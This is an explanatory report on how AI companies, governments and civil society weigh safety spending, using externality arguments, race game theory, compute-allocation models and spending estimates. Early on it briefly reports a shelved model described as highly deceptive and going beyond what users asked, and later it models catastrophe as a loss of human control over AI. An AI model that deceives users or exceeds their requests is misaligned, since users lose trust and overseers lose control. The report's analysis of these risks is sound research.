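# What AI companies, governments and civil society want on safety spending

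## The three groups and what separates their interests

Safety spending is the money, computing power, staff time or sales that someone gives up, or the delay they accept, to lower the risk of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies, governments and civil society organisations all say they want safe AI. They disagree about how much to give up for it and who should give it up, largely because the people who make these sacrifices differ from the people AI could harm.

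If a company holds back a finished model for six more weeks of testing, it earns nothing from the model during that time and may lose customers to rivals. Its investors and employees who own stock share the loss. People who would have used the model have to wait, and some of them may have needed it. Most of the gain goes to others. If testers find and repair a flaw, the people it would have hurt are better off, though many of them are not customers and most will never know. Rivals also gain because they face a slower competitor, and a government is less likely to face an emergency.

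Two companies made similar choices in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI dropped the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, the Associated Press reported in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

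On November 30 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay comes at an earlier stage than withholding a finished product, but it carries the same kind of cost. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's price is thin evidence of how investors saw the delay, since the same announcement covered staff transfers and proposals for new laws, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But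 it is a reason not to assume that a company that delays must end up worse off.

### Who belongs to each group

An AI company is a firm that develops or sells AI models. Government means state bodies, which make rules, fund research, buy AI systems and compete with other states. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups, unions and academic bodies. It does not include the general public, whose views may differ from those of the groups that speak for it.

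The boundaries between the groups are not always clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It lists civil society reviewers separately from industry reviewers, but the civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation.

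Interests also differ within each group. In an AI company, investors want a return, while safety staff are employed to find reasons for caution. At Anthropic, the same person can have both interests. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so a safety researcher who argues for a delay may also be arguing for something that would lower the value of their own shares. Anthropic has an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a fight over holding a model back for a couple of months. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s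 IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

Staff also act apart from their employers. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety, spoke in November to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

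Within a government, interests differ by ministry. A trade ministry is responsible for investment and exports, so it has reason to see six weeks of testing as a competitive setback. A security ministry has reason to support testing because it would have to deal with an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it may also want the strongest models before a foreign rival has them. Some governments put economic and security concerns in one office. Britain's Minister for AI and Online Safety, Kanishka Narayan, works in the department responsible for innovation, and wrote of security, opportunity and growth together in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw emphasised a different priority in another foreword, tying safety to fair access to computing power and data.

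Civil society groups mean different things by "safety". Rights groups tend to work on discrimination, surveillance and privacy, often in systems already in use. Catastrophic-risk groups worry about engineered diseases or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Both want companies to spend more, but bias audits and tests for dangerous capabilities draw on the same budget. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but the 2026 edition concentrates on the frontier risks.

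Even people who fear an AI catastrophe disagree on what to do about it. Many of them once considered Anthropic an ally, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, now says it is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

### Costs that fall on someone else

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a model carries an expected harm of 100 units, meaning the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability. The company that built it would bear 10 of those units, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the other 90. A safety measure that costs 20 would prevent all of the harm, a net gain of 80 for everyone taken together. But the company would pay 20 to save itself 10, so it declines, even if it isn't reckless and wishes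 no one ill. It would also decline any equally effective measure that costs between 10 and 100, though each would produce a net gain overall.

The other groups weigh costs and benefits differently. If 60 of the 100 units of harm would fall on one country's residents, a government that counts only those residents would come out 40 ahead by paying the 20 itself. It would refuse a measure that costs 70, though, because it doesn't count the harm prevented abroad. A campaign group may represent people who could be harmed and who pay nothing towards prevention. If it counts only the harm, it will support spending 150 to prevent 100, which is a net loss for everyone taken together. The company therefore has a financial incentive to want too little safety spending, while a group that pays none of the cost can want too much.

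The figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues describe the same mechanism. They write that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. For example, when AI makes intimate images of people without their consent, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They conclude only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms, and they note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. There is little evidence so far on how well those measures work over the long term.

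If courts made the company pay for more than 20 of the 100 units of harm, it would buy the measure voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing liability law can do that for AI, because victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and because responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firms that build on it and its users. Developers also know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but outsiders often do not, so a regulator or a charity may be unable to tell whether the expected harm is 100 units or 5.

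Safety also has a positive externality. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, treats it as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A low risk of world war is one of the paper's examples. The benefits of a safety measure spread to everyone while its costs stay with whoever paid, so each company or country has a reason to free-ride, or benefit while others pay. The paper allows for an exception, since a powerful state may gain so much from a public good that it provides it whatever others do, as the government did in the earlier example when it paid 20 to save its residents 60.

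Delay also has external costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay that argues for slower development, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If holding back a model costs the company 20 and costs patients and other users 90, the delay costs 110 to prevent 100 in harm. The company would be right to release the model, although it could not tell this from its own accounts. The externality argument shows that companies will tend to ignore harm to outsiders, but not that every delay is worthwhile.

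### Interest, preference and position

Sums like these concern a group's interest, which is what would actually leave it better off. Its preference is how it ranks the possible outcomes, whether or not it discloses that ranking. Its position, or stated preference, is what it says it supports or opposes.

A person's interest, preference and stated position can all differ. Suppose a woman owns a top-floor flat under a failing roof. The repair is in her interest, because her share would cost far less than the damage from a leak. But she believes the roof will last another ten years, and she would prefer to do nothing. At the owners' meeting she says she supports the repair but would like two more quotes first, because she does not want to look mean in front of the neighbours. The neighbours hear only her position. A surveyor could tell them that the repair is in her interest, but to learn her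 preference they would probably have to wait and see what she does when the builder asks for a deposit.

An AI company can be in much the same situation. Careful testing is in its interest because a serious accident might ruin it, but its managers may think an accident unlikely and prefer to release. Its spokespeople may still call for caution, either because they believe in it or to please customers, regulators or staff. People within a company disagree, so in practice its preference is whatever those with the final word prefer. This is why the rules for dissolving Anthropic's trust matter.

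Matching positions are weak evidence of matching preferences. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A slower race can suit whoever is in front, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Altman also welcomed the idea when OpenAI was behind.

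### Waiting for the other side

A company's choices about safety also depend on what it expects its rivals to do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own, but it isn't necessarily a good outcome. When a whole concert audience is standing, anyone who sits down can't see the stage, so everyone keeps standing even if they would all rather sit.

Two companies that each have a finished model may face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to test for six more weeks or release at once. In that case, each does better by releasing, whatever the other does, because it wins the market if its rival tests and avoids falling behind if its rival releases. So both release, although each would have preferred that both test. Promising to test does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

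An assurance game differs in that a company would rather test if it is sure its rival will too, perhaps because it thinks a six-week lead is not worth the risk of a disaster. It releases early only if it expects the rival to do so. This game has two equilibria, one in which both companies test and one in which neither does, and mistrust alone can keep them in the worse one.

Reliable information about the other side may be enough to get companies to cooperate in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, something like a fine or a legal duty has to change what each company stands to gain.

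Amodei's September plan has features of the assurance game. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Amodei called the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The second step, common limits on the pace of development, would need other companies in democratic countries to take part, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The third would need agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

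Yet a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also say "we will slow down if the others do", because it too wants its rivals to slow down. It would act differently from a sincere company only once those rivals had slowed down, when it would break its word and quietly speed up. Outside evaluators would make this harder to hide, which is a point in favour of Amodei's first step whichever game the companies are in.

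The two delays of autumn 2026 do not settle which game that is. Neither company waited for a binding rule, and in a strict prisoner's dilemma neither should have delayed first. But a company may itself benefit from a delay, for instance by avoiding an accident, and outsiders cannot easily check how much it gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was simply between training runs.

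Another commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, gave a reason why even a frightened company might not stop alone. Its leaders may believe that things have about an 80% chance of going well if they build advanced AI quickly themselves, but only about 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then seem worse to them than continuing, however much they dislike the 20% chance of things going badly. But the leaders of every company can believe this about themselves, and if they do, none of them stops.

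## What counts as safety spending and how much is spent

Delay is only one form of safety spending, and the others can be just as hard to see from outside. An AI company pays researchers to study how models go wrong, and gives them computing power (compute) that could have trained a stronger model or served customers. Testing and audits also take staff time and compute, though outsiders may share the cost. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

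Companies also have to pay for security to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that are needed to run it. A company may also give up sales or features for safety, for instance by withholding a model from some customers or training it to be worse at dangerous tasks. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models so that safety measures could keep up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites the filing.

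### Costs with two purposes

Many of these costs also serve purposes other than lowering the risk of harm. One way to isolate the safety spending is to estimate how much the company would still pay for a measure if it did everything it does now except reduce harm, and subtract that from the measure's actual cost.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. A company would pay for most of this training just to make a chatbot good enough to sell. If the company also hires people to look for dangerous answers, that extra cost is safety spending.

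Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better use of human feedback. None were on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or on limiting the damage from a model that might be working against its developer. Companies may have researched these topics privately, but the pattern is what one would expect if they favour safety research that also improves their products.

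Security spending also serves both commercial and safety purposes. A company would protect its model weights from rivals even if a stolen model could not hurt anyone. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service may cost far more. If the company pays the extra cost because a stolen model could help someone attack a power grid, that extra cost counts as safety spending.

A company that delays a launch for purely commercial reasons, such as waiting for new chips, may lower risk but gives up nothing for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay would count for little as safety spending if the company was between training runs anyway. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case, because a model that goes beyond what users ask is both a hazard and a bad product.

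This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would have done otherwise. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, which seeks a rule to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. They conclude that the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort activities by their real effect, and they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research go uncounted. That is sensible for a limit, but the same rule would underestimate safety spending.

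### The safety tax and how companies avoid it

The "safety tax" is the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. It can be much smaller than a company's total safety spending, since some of that spending may pay for itself. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and build it into a model of competing developers:

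safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The parameter A sets how productive safety work is, and α sets how quickly safety improves with more compute. θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

Suppose α is 0.5, θ is 1, and a company's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If the company doubles its model's performance and leaves its safety compute unchanged, the odds halve to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. To get back to 90%, it must use four times as much safety compute, because safety grows only with the square root of that compute. If θ were zero, the company could double performance without losing safety. Jensen and colleagues expect a low or even negative θ where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

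OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI had also paused some frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to.

A company can save money on safety by skipping a measure, such as testing for a certain hazard. It can also postpone the measure, releasing a model now and repairing it when complaints arrive. Or it can shift the burden to others. Business customers may have to check the model's work and build their own safeguards, and the public bears any harm that gets through. Donors also pay the staff of METR, an evaluator that companies might otherwise fund, though taking the companies' money would make it less independent.

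### What companies, governments and donors spend

Anthropic has published one direct figure, an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate is self-reported and covers a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its measurements would change if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

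Anthropic's stock-market filing, which Gan also uses, allows a rough conversion into dollars. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. In the first half of the year, at least 73% of its compute spending was not for serving paying customers. If that 73% was all research and the July week was typical, safety research used about $240 million of compute in the quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year. The true figure could be lower, because the 73% also includes free users and internal use. The estimate leaves out salaries, security and lost sales.

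Gan cites outside estimates that OpenAI devoted about three quarters of its compute spending to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Those shares include some safety work, but they do not show how much. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead can't be used as a safety share comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because it is an addition to computing costs, while Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute.

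In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is a share of compute, while a budget also includes salaries, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. That difference could explain the whole gap only if Anthropic's safety work relies unusually heavily on staff rather than compute.

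In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose of every computing job and publish the totals. In their example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one. They argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of the scheme, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

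Governments and donors pay for safety work that does not appear in any company's accounts. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models, and the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law. Their budgets are not directly comparable, because enforcement works largely by making companies spend their own money.

Charitable funding for AI safety depends partly on the success of the companies it is meant to make safer. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) lists employees of frontier AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of this money, and suspects that other large donors also have much of their wealth in AI. Donations could therefore collapse if AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value. A commenter on Chen's draft thought this might not matter much, because the money would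 be less needed if AI progress had stalled.

### How much a society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people would pay to avoid dying. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

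Jones has to assume how much spending would lower the risk. In his baseline, AI carries a one-time 1% risk of human extinction in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations here. On these assumptions, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

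Since the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, letting the extinction risk vary from 0 to 2%. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs each person $85,000 and lowers extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, brings only about 41 cents of benefit. Jones gets a different answer because his formula includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but appears to include the cost of only one. If all ten years of cost are included and the other baseline assumptions stay the same,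 spending is worth its cost only when the extinction risk is above about 2.5%.

In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected calculation still supports spending several percent of GDP a year. But that result depends heavily on how much spending can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis calls for governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the interests of people in the far future.

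Current spending is far below even the low end of these estimates. One percent of US GDP is about $850 per person a year. Anthropic spends roughly $1 billion a year on safety compute, or about $3 per American. Other companies, governments and donors also spend on safety, but the total would have to be nearly 300 times Anthropic's figure to reach 1% of GDP.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

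A company that wants more compute for safety has to take it from other uses. Gan models a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents these numbers and the compute shares as scenario inputs, not estimates.

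Safety research in the model builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by studying models already in use. At a 5% share, the speed is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 1. Doubling the share to 10% gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.41, or about 1.21, so learning is only 21% faster. Doubling the speed would take 45% of all compute, the same share customers get at the start. This rule is also an assumption.

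If the compute for safety comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule but people get less use out of current models. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level and customers wait longer for better models. Gan compares the two options by the total service customers lose. The main comparison allows a loss of 11.5% of the service they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

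| Source and timing of extra safety compute | Customer service lost | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 0% | 75% |
| Customers, constant share | 11.5% | 58% |
| Customers, share varies over time | 11.5% | 51% |
| Customers and research, share varies over time | 11.5% | 50–51% |
| Customers, share varies over time | 69.1% | 30% |
| Customers and research, share varies over time | 69.1% | 14.5–21% |

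The fall from 75% to 51% therefore requires no slowdown in capability research, but it depends on doing safety work early. Safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share drops back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger, and customers lose less early on because the models are still weak. Postponing safety work does considerable harm in this model, though it can look like the least harmful way to save.

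When customers can lose only a little service, the best source of compute for safety depends on whether research compute can serve customers after the takeoff period. If it can do so straight away, ending the takeoff period early is valuable, so the compute for safety should come from customers' share now. If chips built for training are of little use to customers, delay does less harm, and some of the compute should come from research too. The break-even point is when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period.

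Changing the inputs can reverse the answer. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute at the start, cutting it becomes the cheaper option, however much compute customers could use later. Gan compares this threshold with the at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending that did not go to paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. That is reasonable, but not all of the 73% is research, so the research share may be below 64%.

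The size of the benefit is less certain than the comparison between sources. The model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help keep its successors safe. In one of Gan's tests, the danger continues after that period, and a constant safety share chosen under the 11.5% limit leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99%. The model also assumes a single company that obeys a regulator. Gan adds rivals in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where each company must also consider what it could lose by slowing down.

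## Why competing companies spend less on safety than they would jointly choose

A cautious company may lose the market to a competitor that takes bigger risks, so companies may each spend less on safety than they would if they decided together. Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), but a smaller game is enough to show the problem.

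### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are each trying to be first with a very capable AI system, and each must choose to be careful or fast. The winner earns 100 units of profit unless there is a catastrophe. Each company's expected payoff is:

payoff = (1 − r) × w × 100 − r × L

Here r is the risk of catastrophe, w is the company's chance of winning, and L is what the company itself would lose in a catastrophe, excluding harm to everyone else. Each company loses L, whichever of them causes the catastrophe.

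The numbers in this example are invented. When both companies are careful, r is 5% and each has a 50% chance of winning. When only one is fast, r is 15% and the fast company has an 80% chance of winning. When both are fast, r is 20% and each again has a 50% chance.

If L is 100, two careful companies each have an expected payoff of 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100, or 42.5. The table shows one company's payoff for every pair of choices.

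| L = 100 | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 42.5 | 2 |
| Fast | 53 | 20 |

In both columns, the company does better by being fast. Its rival faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 20 each, less than half of what each would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies could decide together, they would both be careful, because their combined payoff would be 85, compared with 55 if one is fast and 40 if both are.

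A larger loss changes the game.

| L = 300 | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 32.5 | −28 |
| Fast | 23 | −20 |

This is an assurance game, in which each company does best by matching its rival. Two fast companies therefore keep racing, even though each loses 20. A company that slowed down alone would lose 28, because it would give up most of its chance of winning and still face a 15% risk of catastrophe.

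| L = 500 | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 22.5 | −58 |
| Fast | −7 | −60 |

With a loss this large, being careful is always better, though only by 2 units when the rival is fast.

The points where the game changes follow from the payoff formula. Against a careful rival, going fast raises a company's expected profit from 47.5 to 68, a gain of 20.5, and adds 10 percentage points of risk. The company prefers to be careful when the extra expected loss is bigger than the extra profit:

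0.10 × L > 20.5, so L > 205

Against a fast rival, going fast raises expected profit from 17 to 40, a gain of 23, but adds only 5 points of risk:

0.05 × L > 23, so L > 460

When L is between 205 and 460, the outcome depends on what each company expects its rival to do. At L = 300, a company should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will be careful too. That threshold is about 89% at L = 220 and about 13% at L = 400. Liability law could also raise L by making companies pay for more of the harm to others, which could move them from one table to the next.

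Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three zones in a much more detailed model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster grows as the more advanced company gets further ahead of that knowledge. At low risk, the only equilibrium is a race. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a company in the lead will stop at some point and wait for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. The companies care only about their own profits, so any restraint in this model comes from self-interest. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain but does not rule out a race.

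### Whether one company's caution lowers the risk

At L = 500, a company slows down even beside a fast rival because its own caution cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. If its caution made no difference and the risk stayed at 20%, a careful company would get 16 − 0.2L and a fast one 40 − 0.2L. The expected loss from a catastrophe would be the same either way, so being fast would be better by 24 however large L was.

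*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) bases a theory of AI races on this cancellation. In the model, competitors deploy their systems even when they expect a net loss, and a worse potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do so. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

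A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, comes to a more hopeful conclusion from similar assumptions. The first powerful AI again decides everyone's fate, but if both sides pause there is no risk at all. A side that breaks the pause gambles on getting the prize rather than doom, and it is a bad gamble when:

risk of doom > prize ÷ (prize + loss from doom)

A 10% risk of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if doom is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a side whose rival has paused isn't about to lose.

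Tan considers a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will speed up, while the LessWrong post is about whether two sides that have paused would stay paused. Both arguments can be right, because a shared danger may be enough to sustain an agreement but not to start one.

How much one company's caution reduces risk also depends on the kind of danger. If each company's model might independently escape human control, a careful company removes one source of risk. Its caution helps much less if criminals can switch to a rival's poorly guarded model, or if the first powerful AI determines the outcome for everyone.

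### How much the winner takes

A company's incentive to hurry depends on how much of the market it can win by moving faster. In the game, a fast company has an 80% chance of beating a careful one. Changing only that probability changes both thresholds substantially.

| Fast company's chance against a careful one | Careful is better if the rival is careful and L is above | Careful is better whatever the rival does if L is above |
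|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | 120 |
| 80% | 205 | 460 |
| 100% | 375 | 800 |

Tan's model is close to the bottom row. Tan assumes that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level, gains such an advantage that the runner-up gets almost nothing. An outcome this lopsided is easier to imagine for states seeking military dominance than for companies, which have so far sold competing AI models to customers who can switch.

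But companies can race without a winner-takes-all prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies earn profits continuously, with the one ahead earning more, and they still race when the risk is low.

Companies could also agree in advance to share the prize. If the winner gave a third of its profit to the loser, the 80% row would become the 60% row, and at L = 300 both companies would be careful whatever each expected the other to do. Tan calculates that a large enough share for the loser would stop companies from racing at a loss. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to a race like the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. But the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming far richer and more powerful than the company it owed.

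Halving the prize for winning from 100 to 50 halves both thresholds, so companies that overestimate the prize will race when they would be better off being careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may be making this mistake, and that racing also makes rivals more likely to race.

### What happens when more companies join

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, each team chooses:

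safety = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (losing would be as bad as a disaster).

With two teams and both μ and enmity (e) at 1, safety is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. Company leaders who believe that AI will go well only if they control it have high enmity in this sense, even if they bear their rivals no ill will.

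Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know one another's skill. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the lead is often small. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and react. Companies that expect to compete for years are closer to the second case, which strengthens the argument for letting outside evaluators see unreleased models.

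*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the company down. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. For example, two companies with 60 researchers each might each assign 20 to safety. If the same 120 people worked for four companies, each company might assign only 5 of its 30. The total number of safety researchers would fall from 40 to 20, and the winning company would have had only 5 people working on the safety of its AI.

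Once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of building AGI turns from positive to negative for the companies, but they still race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning applies in the two-company game at L = 300, where a company would expect to lose 20 by racing but 45 by dropping out and leaving its rival to carry on alone at a 15% risk.

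In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. With few companies, extra money or compute can lower the risk, probably because AGI is still worth having, so a company with more to spend puts some of it into making sure the AI works safely. In a crowded market, extra resources add to the risk. A limit on compute could therefore help when there are many companies and do harm when there are few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Companies already in the market would have their own reasons to like that plan, and customers might pay higher prices.

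AI companies keep raising more money, so it is questionable to assume that they share a fixed pool of resources. A new company can bring its own investors and chips without leaving the others with less. In Gan's racing model, each company keeps its own compute when another joins, but competition still leads them to put more of it into capability research. Two companies put in 11% of their compute, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that the danger from each company shrinks as the number of companies grows. If it does not shrink, a company's research share can fall as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

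### How much faster a race goes

Gan's racing model has three companies in the same takeoff period as the single-company model. Each chooses how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

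Two forces push the companies to go faster than they would jointly choose. One is the hazard externality, meaning that each company counts only its own third of the risk its speed adds. The other is the contest for the prize, in which a head start raises one company's chance of winning only by lowering the others', so the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

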